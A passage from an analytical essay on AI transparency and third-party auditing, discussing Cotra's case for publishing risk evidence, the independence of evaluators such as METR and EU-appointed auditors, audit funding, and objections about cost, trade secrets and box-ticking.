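An audit compares a claim with evidence, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies haven't yet supplied enough of either. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes about the risk that people lose control of AI systems and finds companies' claims about that risk "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. The first need is therefore to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

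The point also applies to ordinary products. An auditor can't test Microsoft's statement that accuracy "may vary", because no result could contradict it. An auditor could check a claim such as "fewer than two serious errors per 100 notes, in a test on 5,000 visits", but would also need to know what counts as a serious error, which was the difficulty with the figure that Pieces advertised.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusion. Competitors can learn which safety methods work, and social and legal barriers make this hard to do privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, can join the argument about standards. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire "overly-friendly" ones.

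That last reason is the most relevant here, because a friendly auditor could move the conflict of interest from the developer's document to the auditor's. But an audit doesn't strictly require publication. Financial auditors read confidential records and publish a short opinion, which investors find useful because standards define what it means. Cotra's argument is strongest where no such standards exist, as is the case for control of advanced AI and largely for the accuracy of medical notes.

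Cotra has an interest in the proposal, since METR would have more work if companies and governments wanted more outside investigations. But the proposal would also expose METR to more criticism. Cotra admits that METR has not fully met the standard. In its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

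Outside testers differ in how much they depend on the developer.

| Tester | Who controls access | Limits on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital researchers who test a product their hospital uses, as with Epic's sepsis model | Mainly the hospital | They can publish a damaging result, but don't see the developer's internal tests |
| An invited evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic | The developer | Sees unpublished evidence, but the developer can redact its own public report and may not invite the evaluator back |
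| An auditor whom the EU's AI Office appoints | The AI Office, which can order a company to give access | The AI Office must respect business secrets when it publishes a decision |
| An auditor placed inside a company, as a California bill proposes | The law, if the bill passes | May grow close to the staff |

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office the power to appoint independent auditors. It can also inspect premises and fine companies that give it misleading information. It supervises AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It could therefore examine OpenAI's ChatGPT, but national authorities would normally be responsible for a product such as Dragon Copilot, which Microsoft builds on another company's models.

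The most intrusive option is California's proposed Assure Act, which would put outside auditors inside large AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors who spend months in a company should notice things that a three-week visitor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped. But they would also get to know the people they are judging, which could make them less impartial.

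A developer that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The same worry arises in financial auditing, where companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Customers could pay instead. If each of the 1,744 US hospitals with a note-taking tool in mid-2025 contributed $1,000, they would have about $1.7 million for a joint test. That would remove the developer's influence over the fee, but hospitals that had already bought a product might not welcome a report showing that they had chosen badly.

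Jobs can also create a conflict of interest. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, Marta Ziosi and 12 co-authors argue that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. One co-author has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the state agency that receives companies' reports, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. The guide discloses all three moves, and they don't make its advice wrong. But few people understand AI systems well, and an evaluator may hope to work one day for the company under review.

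Someone other than the developer could also write the label itself, as a Hugging Face employee did in Liang and colleagues' trial. An outside author loses no sales by describing a fault plainly. But an author who relies on public information can't report a test that the developer never published. Unless the author could also see unpublished test results or run new tests, an independent label would mostly improve the wording.

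### Signs that a rule has changed a document

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the same developer's documents before and after a rule took effect. For Article 13, nobody can make that comparison until the rule applies. It should then be fairly easy, because a developer that sells the same hiring tool in Europe and the United States will have to give detailed instructions only to its European customers. If the rule works, those customers should receive accuracy figures that American customers don't, or the developer should start giving the figures to everyone.

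Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, but its effect is hard to isolate. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models score higher for transparency, but more open companies were probably more willing to sign. Chae and colleagues did their count five months after the duty began, but they included older models, which have until 2027 to comply, and free ones, which may be exempt. The 79 percent without a usage policy is therefore not a measure of noncompliance.

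The effects of SB 53 and M-26-04 are also difficult to assess because both accept documents that large developers were already publishing. A full set of system cards in 2026 therefore wouldn't show that either rule had any effect. A better sign would be new content, such as a company naming its outside evaluators for the first time. Ziosi and colleagues treat California's law partly as an experiment whose results can inform later policy.

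Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure can work. One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said regulation is one of the few things that make companies run an evaluation, and Texas required Pieces to explain its accuracy figures. Epic also revised its definition of sepsis and its advice to hospitals after researchers criticised its first model. But it changed the product at the same time and had customers to win back, so the revisions can't be attributed to the criticism alone.

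### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Companies object that disclosure is expensive. Chae and colleagues discuss a broader objection, that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, impose costs and displace more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. That reply works for an engineer at Microsoft, but it doesn't address the Dutch clinicians who doubted they would have time to read about a model.

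The cost also depends on whether the developer has already run the test. Microsoft could publish results for Copilot Cowork with only some editing, while a ten-person company might have to pay for a large study of accents. The EU has simplified the technical file that firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million prepare for the authorities, but Article 13 still requires these firms to give deployers full instructions.

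Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold how a model was built than to withhold its error rate, but the rules don't clearly distinguish the two. Article 53 protects confidential business information in general terms, and M-26-04 tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In each case, the developer initially decides what is secret.

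Security is a better reason for withholding details, because a full account of how an attacker got past an agent's safeguards could help the next attacker. But a developer can usually publish how often test attacks succeeded without publishing the attacks, as Anthropic did for its Chrome extension in 2025.

Box-ticking is probably the hardest problem to solve, because a company can satisfy a list without telling anyone what they need to know. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should decide who a report is for, concentrate on facts that could change that reader's decision, and use the same topics and methods every year. Partnership on AI, which promotes its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope. Of their suggestions, consistent topics and methods would help deployers most. If every vendor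 of note-taking software had to report error rates for the same recordings in the same table, a hospital would see immediately which vendor had left a row blank.
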